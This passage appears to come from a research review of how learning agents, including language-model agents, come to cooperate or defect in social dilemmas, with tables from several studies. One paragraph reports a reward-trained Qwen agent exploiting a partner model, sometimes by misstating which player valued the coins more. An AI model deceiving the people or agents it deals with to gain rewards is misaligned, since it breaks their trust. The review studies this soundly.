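Telling agents exactly who their partner was reduced cooperation more. With a one-move record, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Son and colleagues explain that a defector then has to learn only how to treat the one partner it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately to retaliate against each agent that exploits it. With records of five or ten moves, agents relied less on identity, and mutual cooperation rose above 50%.

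Agents in the Observer Model also need to recognize their partners, but only to look up what they remember about them. An agent's move depends only on whether its partner last cooperated or defected, so what it learns from one exploiter applies to all the others.

### The studies side by side

The table shows how much the agents cooperated under each combination of choice and information. The last column includes studies with a public score instead of a last move.

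| | No information | Own experience | Some information from others' games | Everyone's last action or a public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No choice** | Defection (Russell and colleagues, control) | Mostly cooperation when random pairs play long games (Merrill and McAvoy) | 73% among ten agents that gossip (Song and colleagues) | Mostly defection on dense networks (Son and colleagues); defection (Anastassacos and colleagues, control; Dasgupta and Musolesi, no punishment) |
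| **Exit option** | Empty | About 75%, or 60% with longer rules (Russell and colleagues) | Empty | About 85% (Leung and Turrini) |
| **Full choice** | Empty | Under 20%, or over 40% if both partners update (Leung and colleagues) | Over 90% with one onlooker; about 85% with the full record 30% of the time (Leung and colleagues) | Large majority of games (Anastassacos and colleagues); cooperation spreads, but under 30% with identities (Son and colleagues); defection when punishing is costly (Dasgupta and Musolesi) |

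Two of the three empty cells are hardly worth filling, because an agent that knows nothing about any candidate can only pick at random, and an agent that can leave learns what its partner did as soon as it sees its own payoff. The third would be more useful, because experimenters could show agents with an exit option a newcomer's last move only some of the time and measure how much of this information the agents need.

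Two of the filled cells are also incomplete. No study here combines random onlookers with random matching, so we don't know whether the onlookers in the Observer Model would help without partner choice. Song and colleagues' gossiping agents come closest, but they learned their own scoring rules in a much harder game. Also, no study gave agents a new random partner every round while letting them remember how each individual had treated them.

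The network study of loyalty by Leung and colleagues doesn't fit in the table, because its agents copied their moves in the game from neighbours instead of learning them.

The most puzzling contrast is in the column for own experience, where agents that could only leave cooperated far more than agents that could pick anyone. Easier payoffs can't explain this, since exploiting a cooperator gained 2 in the exit experiment and 1 in the other. Training time might explain it, because the agents with the exit option had millions of episodes. They also explored differently, and there were 20 of them instead of 30.

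Information from others' games may matter more under full choice partly because it makes up for agents' inability to refuse a partner. Under full choice, an exploiter could return to the same victim every round, whereas with the exit option the victim could leave.

The two exit experiments are easier to compare because they had the same payoffs, number of agents, episode length, learning rate and exploration scheme, although the order of decisions and the details of the learning update differed. Agents that saw a newcomer's last move reached nearly 80% cooperation by episode 100,000 and later about 85%. Agents that saw nothing needed about fifty times as long to reach 75%. When agents can leave, information about strangers seems to make cooperation much faster to learn and somewhat more common, but agents can learn to cooperate without it. Population size may also matter less when agents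 can leave. Leung and Turrini found practically the same results with 40 and 60 agents, whereas the Observer Model needed a second onlooker with 50.

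## Disputed question: do learners reach the cooperation that theory allows?

Equilibrium conditions identify where cooperation can last once agents have reached it. Agents that learn from scratch may never reach it, and most of the Q-learners that had a good social norm but no other help did not. Learners also sometimes cooperate where no equilibrium supports it.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the cooperation that theory allows and the cooperation that Q-learners reach in 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and compared the Q-learners with people in the same games.

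### Learners and people in twelve dilemmas

In every version, a player got 50 for exploiting a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for being exploited. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor γ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation if γ is at least 0.72 with a reward of 32, 0.40 with a reward of 40, or 0.08 with a reward of 48. Cooperation was therefore sustainable in every version except the one with a reward of 32 and γ = 0.5.

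The learners stayed in fixed pairs and remembered the last round. They began with random moves and gradually explored less. Random exploration alone led them to try each move in each situation about 20 times. Training normally ended when neither learner had changed its preferred moves for 100 million rounds. Kasberger and colleagues then recorded 1,000 more rounds without learning, and repeated this 1,000 times for each version. In a second set of runs, the learners tried each move at random about 1,000 times.

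For four of the versions, 240 people played in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Data for the other eight came from earlier experiments. The human rates include rounds in which people were still learning, which if anything favours the algorithms.

The table orders the versions by how confident a player must be that its partner will cooperate. Suppose a player has to choose between grim trigger and always defecting. With a reward of 40 and γ = 0.95, grim trigger earns 275 more than always defecting if the partner also plays grim trigger, and 13 less if the partner always defects. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the chance that the partner plays it exceeds 13/288, or about 5%.

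| Reward for mutual cooperation | γ | Minimum chance of meeting grim trigger | Learners, little exploration | Learners, much exploration | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | No chance is enough | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 81% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 72% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 38% | 3% | 0% | 45% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 22% | 9% | 0% | 36% |
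| 48 | 0.75 | 16% | 31% | 27% | 68% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 10% | 38% | 8% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 9% | 39% | 20% | 80% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 6% | 66% | 81% | 89% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 5% | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 3% | 60% | 91% | 88% |

People cooperated more than the learners that explored little in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. In the other four, the averages still differed by 14 to 41 points, but the learners' results varied widely from run to run and there were only six to eight independent groups of people.

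The learners cooperated only when a cooperative equilibrium existed, and not always then. With a reward of 40, such an equilibrium requires a γ of at least 0.40. At γ = 0.75, people cooperated 60% of the time, but the learners almost never did.

More exploration made the learners' results more extreme. They cooperated more than 80% of the time in the three easiest versions and at most 27% of the time in the others. They therefore needed a much larger margin than the equilibrium condition requires, probably because the condition assumes a partner that already plays grim trigger, whereas a learner's first partner moves almost at random.

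Longer memory did not always produce the cooperation that theory allows. Learners that remembered two rounds and explored a lot cooperated at least 97% of the time in the three easiest versions, but only 17% of the time when the reward was 40 and γ was 0.9.

Whether learners cooperate depends heavily on which equilibrium is available, as the version with a reward of 32 and γ = 0.95 shows. When exploration was high, 92% of learners always defected. Kasberger and colleagues say win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium there, but their payoffs imply otherwise. An agent that defects once against win-stay-lose-shift earns 50 and then 25, worth 73.75 after discounting, while cooperating in both rounds is worth only 62.4. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game, so the learners could have reached a cooperative equilibrium, though not a forgiving one.

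Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people do better because they bring a lifetime of experience with cooperation and can infer each other's intentions. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### New partners after each repeated game

People in the laboratory changed partners after each repeated game, while the learners kept the same partner throughout. Kasberger and colleagues therefore also placed learners in groups of ten and paired them at random after each game. Each pair still played a whole repeated game, which lasted 20 rounds on average at γ = 0.95, so its members could reciprocate.

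Cooperation stayed below 10% unless γ was 0.95 and the reward was 40 or 48. The gap between learners and people was therefore larger in the set-up that most resembled the human experiments.

Learners with a permanent partner hardly ever learned grim trigger, but in groups of ten it became the main cooperative strategy and win-stay-lose-shift disappeared. In the games where people cooperated most, they mostly used grim trigger, Tit-for-Tat and variants of these.

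One possible reason is that a grim-trigger punishment now lasted only until the end of the game, so a slip no longer ended cooperation permanently. This can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation rates and main strategies stayed similar when the same two learners played one repeated game after another, which also gave them a fresh start each time. Either the change of partner or the longer training made the difference. Training took longer because it continued until all ten agents had settled on a strategy.

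Merrill and McAvoy found the opposite. Their selfish agents learned to cooperate when they changed partners between repeated games and to defect when they kept the same partner. These agents learned probabilities of cooperating, so they could forgive defection some of the time, whereas a Q-learner settles on one move in each situation. This difference might explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested the other's learners.

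### How chance helps

When an agent learns from a limited number of rounds, its estimates depend partly on chance. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that this randomness roughly doubles the rate of cooperation, to 80% or more.

The agents played in fixed pairs and remembered the last round. One of the two games was the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and every payoff divided by four. The agents learned by a close relative of Q-learning in which the value of the next situation depends on the moves the agent would actually make there, including random ones.

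Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance in order to isolate its effect. In the simplest version, each agent switched at once to the best reply to its partner's current rule. There are 16 such rules, so two agents can start from 256 combinations. At most four of these led to win-stay-lose-shift, whatever the payoffs, patience or exploration rate.

Agents did better when they learned gradually, moving their estimates only part of the way at each update, though they still used exact average results instead of a sample of rounds. At most 40% to 50% of random starting points led to win-stay-lose-shift, and only if the learning rate and exploration rate were both below about 0.1.

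When agents learned from samples of a few thousand rounds, the share reaching cooperation rose above 80%. These runs used a learning rate of 0.3, at which learning from exact averages mostly led to defection, so an easier learning rate does not explain the improvement.

An unusual sample can move a pair of learners out of any outcome, but Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that cooperation prevails because it is harder to leave than the others. The share of pairs that always defected rose and then fell, as did the share playing grim trigger, while the share playing win-stay-lose-shift kept growing.

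Cooperation depended on the agents' settings as well as on chance. It was low at an exploration rate of 0.3, and very little exploration slowed learning. Cooperation also took time to learn. Agents that learned from samples of a few thousand rounds needed on the order of 100,000 rounds, while those that updated after every round, at different settings, needed about a million. Barfuss and Meylahn think that Sandholm and Crites, who studied Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma in 1996, found little cooperation because their runs were too short and their agents explored too little.

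Geng and colleagues attribute their learners' escape from defection to unusual batches of encounters. They calculated that the random part of an update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the random part.

Agents with different batch sizes played a one-shot stag hunt. The payoffs were 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. All runs began with defection, and agents with smaller batches moved to cooperation sooner.

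For batch size B and learning rate α, when agents rarely explore but each batch still contains many random moves, the rate of escape from defection is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\left[-\frac{B\,(P-S)^2}{\alpha\,(R-S)^2}\right]$$

Here an agent loses P − S = 1 by cooperating while its partner defects, and cooperating earns R − S = 4 more when the partner happens to cooperate too. A few encounters with cooperating partners can therefore offset the loss, but a large batch is unlikely to contain enough of them. With α = 0.1, adding ten encounters to the batch makes escape about 500 times rarer.

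Falling back into defection is far less likely in this game, because defecting against a cooperator lowers an agent's payoff by 2, while the partner's move changes a defector's payoff by only 1. But chance does not favour cooperation in every game. If defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of 3.9 instead of 2, the corresponding formula implies that agents would leave cooperation much more readily than defection.

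The stag hunt is also easier than the prisoner's dilemma, since cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Geng and colleagues' learners escaped defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that experiment used only one batch size, 64. In their public goods games, agents that belonged to fewer groups collected smaller batches and reached cooperation sooner, which fits the theory.

However, Barfuss and Meylahn varied the batch size from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found no consistent effect. With learning and exploration rates of 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds quickly produced high cooperation. Smaller batches bring more updates in the same number of rounds and larger fluctuations, either of which can create or undo cooperation. The evidence that chance helps learners escape from defection is therefore stronger than the evidence that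 smaller batches are always better.

### Cooperation without an incentive

Geng and colleagues show that two learners with optimistic starting estimates can keep cooperating most of the time, even though mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot donation game.

Suppose both learners have the same estimates, explore at a rate of ε = 0.1 and ignore future rewards. While both prefer cooperation, each cooperates 95% of the time, so cooperating earns 3.75 on average and defecting earns 4.75. But each defects in only 5% of rounds, so their estimate for defecting rises slowly. When it overtakes the estimate for cooperating, both switch to defection.

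Defecting now earns only 0.25 on average. The learners defect in 95% of rounds, so they soon lower their estimate for defecting. They hardly update their estimate for cooperating, which still reflects the time when both cooperated. Cooperating then has the higher estimate again, and both switch back.

Geng and colleagues call this state a pseudo-equilibrium. It exists if

$$\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{c/b}$$

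which is about 0.55 with b = 5 and c = 1. The share of time during which the learners prefer cooperation is

$$w=\frac12+\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{b(1-\varepsilon)^2-c}{b-c}}$$

This gives 98.5% at ε = 0.1 and 75% at ε = 0.5. Above the threshold, the learners end up defecting. The threshold does not depend on how patient the learners are.

Each learner would still earn 1 more per round by defecting, but it doesn't discover this because its partner's behaviour changes when its own does. The derivation assumes two learners that have identical estimates and update them after every encounter, so it may not hold for a varied population with random matching.

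This kind of cooperation depends on outdated estimates. Kasberger and colleagues cite supporting evidence from pricing experiments by Asker and colleagues. Prices in those experiments quickly fell to the competitive level when learners also updated their estimates for prices they had not chosen, but stayed higher when learners updated only the estimate for the chosen price.

Many of Kasberger and colleagues' own learners cooperated without a stable incentive too. With a reward of 48 and γ = 0.95, 64% of the learners that explored little learned win-shift-lose-shift, a rule that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two agents with this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half the rounds.

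The rule is never an equilibrium, because an agent that always defected against it would alternate between payoffs of 50 and 25, instead of the 48 and 25 it would get by following the rule. Learners that start from constant defection can still arrive at the rule. If both happen to try cooperating after mutual defection at about the same time, each receives 48 and rates that move more highly. Their estimates of what follows from exploiting the partner may still date from when both always defected, which makes exploitation look worse than it is.

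This did not require optimistic starting values. The learners' initial estimates were below even the value of being exploited forever, and five other ways of setting them produced much the same strategies.

### Telling real cooperation from apparent cooperation

A high cooperation rate alone does not show that agents have a reason to cooperate. Experimenters can test whether they do by freezing the other agents and computing the best reply to them. In the pseudo-equilibrium, the best reply to a frozen partner is to defect, whereas a patient agent does best to cooperate with a partner that plays win-stay-lose-shift.

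Geng and colleagues built their theory on this test, and Barfuss and Meylahn computed best replies for all 256 combinations of rules. Both studies applied the test to possible strategies rather than to each trained pair of agents. Kasberger and colleagues identified the strategies their agents had learned and compared some of them with equilibrium conditions. Among studies of other kinds of learners, Weis and colleagues went furthest in applying the test, by training a new agent against a frozen one.

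The best reply has to include lasting changes of behaviour, which Song and colleagues left out when they checked only a single defection.

Raising exploration is easier because it requires no knowledge of the agents' strategies. Kasberger and colleagues ran two separate tests, lengthening the period of random trials in the first and keeping the exploration rate at or above 5% in the second. With a reward of 32 and γ = 0.95, cooperation fell from 38% to 8% in the first test and to 0.4% in the second. Much of the original cooperation therefore probably resulted from too little exploration. None of it came from grim trigger, the only stable cooperative rule available to those learners. With a reward of 40 and the same γ, cooperation instead rose from 55% to 85% in the first test and to 74% in the second.

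But more exploration from the start also changes what agents learn. With a reward of 40 and γ = 0.9, it reduced cooperation from 39% to 20% and 3%, although win-stay-lose-shift is stable in that game when agents rarely explore. Training the agents first and raising exploration afterwards would be more informative.

Too much exploration can also destroy real cooperation. In a fixed pair of Q-learners with b = 5 and c = 1, win-stay-lose-shift stops being stable at an exploration rate of about 0.44, however patient the agents are. The pseudo-equilibrium in the one-shot game persists up to 0.55. A collapse at very high exploration therefore does not prove that the earlier cooperation was only apparent. Barfuss and Meylahn varied exploration in both their equations and their simulations, while Geng and colleagues derived its effect on stability and the pseudo-equilibrium.

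Another test is to insert an agent that always defects and compare its earnings with those of the agents it joins. With b = 5 and c = 1, it would earn 2.5 a round against either win-stay-lose-shift or win-shift-lose-shift, because both rules cooperate with it every other round. That is less than the 4 that two win-stay-lose-shift players each earn when paired together, but more than the 2 that two win-shift-lose-shift players each earn. None of the three studies' main simulations included a permanent defector. Kasberger and colleagues forced agents to deviate in three rounds, but only to identify their partners' strategies.

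To test whether agents can find cooperation without a favourable start, researchers can restart them from constant defection. Geng and colleagues' fixed pairs passed a mild version of this test, in which the initial estimates favoured defection but the first moves were random. A harder version would also keep exploration low from the start. Barfuss and Meylahn started their agents with random estimates, and Kasberger and colleagues started theirs with nearly equal ones.

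Learners that depend on optimistic estimates would usually fail this test, but those that end up with win-shift-lose-shift could pass it, because they can reach that rule from constant defection. Even after a successful restart, researchers would therefore still need to check whether the learned rule is a best reply.

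## Disputed question: do language-model agents need the same conditions?

The learners described so far began with random moves or arbitrary estimates and had to learn to cooperate by trial and error. A language model has already trained on a great deal of human text about fairness, revenge and the prisoner's dilemma, and it can change its behaviour within a conversation without further training. It might therefore cooperate with strangers from the start, or it might reason that defecting brings a higher reward and do that instead.

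The evidence could mean that this prior training replaces the missing infrastructure. It could also mean that the training only makes agents cooperative at first, and that cooperation declines once users favour the agents that earn most or developers train each agent further on its own rewards.

### Six models and four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, with and without mechanisms that make cooperation advantageous. Five of the models date from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The sixth was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

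The prisoner's dilemma was equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The public goods game had three players and multiplied their common pot by 1.5. In the trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who could share the returns or keep them. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. If their claims differed, both received the lower claim, with 2 points added for the player who made it and 2 subtracted for the other.

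The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and labelled the actions neutrally, as A0 and A1. The models were not trained during the games, so they could adapt only by using the history in their prompts.

Without any mechanism, the 2025 models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about 20% of the time. Its cooperation may not have reflected goodwill, because in some cases it identified one action as always better and still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

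The four mechanisms were repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Mediators and contracts changed a single encounter, so they could work between strangers who never met again.

A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players know in advance. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player whose partner delegates then earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating is never worse than defecting.

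A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. If each cooperator collects 2 points from its partner, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2 whatever the partner does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues report payoffs. These convert exactly into cooperation rates in the first two games and into the investor's cooperation rate in the trust game. For the traveller's dilemma, the table instead shows how far the lower claim rose from 2 towards 5.

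| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust (investor) | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 89% | 36% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 67% | 4% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 36% | 10% | 43% | 2% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 81% | 67% | 69% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 78% | 71% | 80% |

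Full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism in the table, so theory alone doesn't explain these differences. Mediators and contracts did best, but mediation requires a third party that sticks to its plan, and contracts require someone to enforce payments.

### The same partner or a new one each round

In the repetition condition, an agent kept the same partner and saw their last three rounds together. In the reputation condition, it got a new random partner every round and saw that partner's last three rounds, which were usually played against other agents. Both conditions had the same payoffs and the same 80% chance of another round, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 77% with repetition and 41% with reputation.

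With changing partners, the models punished defection but did little to reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Punishing also put a defection on the punisher's record, as it does under image scoring, so a few early defections could lead to defection in many later encounters.

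A second version of the reputation condition also showed whom the partner had played, what those agents had done before, and so on down the chain. Average cooperation across the four games fell from 32% to 23%, even though the extra history should help an agent tell a justified refusal from exploitation. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra history, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good.

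Their further tests in the prisoner's dilemma weaken this conclusion. Cooperation averaged 44% in both versions across five combinations of history length and chance of another round. The harm was clearest in the trust game, where investment fell from 67% to 43%.

Longer histories didn't help either. When the visible history was cut from three rounds to two, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 41% to 49% in the simpler version and from 36% to 54% in the other. Cooperation was also higher when the chance of another round was 70% than when it was 80% or 90%, although expecting more rounds should make a good record more valuable. With fixed partners, cooperation stayed between 77% and 86% in all five combinations.

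### Strangers that gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much more cooperation between strangers by letting agents talk about each other. In each round of their donation game, one agent in a random pair decided whether to help the other, and no pair met twice. In the gossip condition, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five graded tones. Without gossip, agents knew only what had happened in their own encounters.

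They tested eight models, with five runs each. The discount factor was 0.99. Cooperation rates were:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

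Even when agents can gossip, always defecting is still an equilibrium, as it was for the ten Q-learners that barely cooperated under a good social norm. But the language models cooperated almost at once. Judging from the published scores, each agent had only four decisions to make per run.

The agents could adapt during a run because they kept a memory of past rounds and wrote reflections on how to do better. But removing the reflections hurt only some of the weaker models. Most of the cooperation therefore came from the gossip and from tendencies the models already had before the game.

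Another test suggests that language models benefit from already sharing the meanings of praise and blame. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0 with no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply. The Q-learners had the same difficulty agreeing on what their labels meant. Language models avoid this problem when they gossip in words. Several models still cooperated less with signals that had agreed meanings than with full messages, so the wording probably helped in other ways too.

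Lin and colleagues similarly say that the gossip experiment tests whether already capable agents can coordinate, whereas their own learner had to discover reputation-based cooperation from gradients alone.

It's less clear why gossip worked so much better than the records in CoopEval. Gossip includes a judgement, which a list of past moves does not. But Tewolde and colleagues also mixed different models in one population, used a harsh prisoner's dilemma, and showed agents only recent rounds. None of these experiments compared gossip with raw records in the same population.

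Some models cooperated even when they had no incentive to. Zhu and colleagues announced a fixed number of rounds, which made defecting throughout the only equilibrium, even with gossip. The models they class as reasoning models mostly defected, but some chat models still cooperated at high rates. This supports the first reading for those chat models, though they did not cooperate at such high rates without gossip.

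### Two stages of prior training

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then on demonstrations of good answers, and usually on preferences or rewards as well. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared these stages in seven families of small open models, including OLMo 3 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B with its Tülu 3 successors. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds without changing partners.

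In a three-player donation game with up to forty past rounds visible, the text-only models cooperated about 54% of the time. The rate fell to 13–16% after training on demonstrations and to 9–12% after the later stage.

The text-only models cooperated 54.3% of the time both when each donation created 2.4 times its cost in benefits and when it created only 1.1 times its cost. A rate near one half that doesn't change with the payoffs could come from nearly arbitrary choices, so these results don't establish that human text makes models cooperative and that later training removes this.

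When Liu and colleagues raised the number of visible rounds from two to forty, average cooperation over six games fell by about 1 percentage point in the text-only models, 8 points after demonstrations and 11 points after the later stage. They suggest that one agent responds to a defection by withdrawing, its partner sees this and withdraws too, and neither readily starts cooperating again. This would also fit CoopEval's finding that shorter records supported more cooperation between strangers.

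More training doesn't always lower cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed only one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training, and a late stage that rewarded following instructions raised cooperation again. These models are also much smaller than most of those in CoopEval, so the percentages may not carry over.

### Erosion under selection and reward training

Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. They started with equal shares of the six models and let each share grow or shrink according to the model's payoff over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, defecting earned more, so more cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared and the population's gain from cooperation fell from 7% to 2% of the maximum. Cooperating earned more when there was repetition, a mediator or a contract, and selection then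 strengthened it. The gain rose from 59% to 99% with repetition and to about 100% with mediators or contracts.

This calculation changes how common each model is but keeps each model's behavior fixed. It also leaves out reputation, the condition closest to random matching with a record, because Tewolde and colleagues could not sensibly reduce the reputation results to payoffs between pairs of models.

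Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had already built selection into the game. Agents were paired at random and could give away part of a resource, which was doubled for the recipient. Donors saw information about the recipient's reputation. The half of each generation that earned more survived, and new agents received strategies from earlier ones. But Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a fixed end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues add that each population contained copies of only one model.

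Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that training can remove a cooperative tendency. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards in two-player games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than it would have by always defecting, but all of them drifted towards defection as training continued.

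The same thing happened in a game in which the players could talk. Each player saw only its own hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin was worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other, so they had to talk to find out who valued the coins more before proposing a split. Giving every coin to the player that valued it more would have earned each player about 50 on average. After training, the agents still told each other the truth about their hands, but each then tried to take all the coins, and they averaged 27.5.

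Models with such training can easily exploit models without it. A Qwen 2.5 7B agent trained against an unchanging GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, sometimes by misstating which player valued the coins more.

Piche and colleagues prevented much of this erosion by changing the learning rule. They adapted a learning-aware method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the rule. The term favours moves that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and moves that hurt the partner when the agent has done worse. Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 2.96 a round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with this term, compared with 1, the payoff for mutual defection, without it.

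A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the resulting model learned to cooperate with it. Cooperation was therefore a good response to the trained model, whereas it was not a good response to GPT-OSS-120B. But two of eight runs still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on OLMo 3 7B in the coin game, all three runs broke down.

Defection took over among these agents even though they kept the same partner throughout each game, so reciprocity could have made cooperation worthwhile. If agents met a new stranger every round and had no record of past behavior, reward training should erode cooperation at least as fast. None of these studies tested that directly, or whether gossip would protect cooperation during such training.
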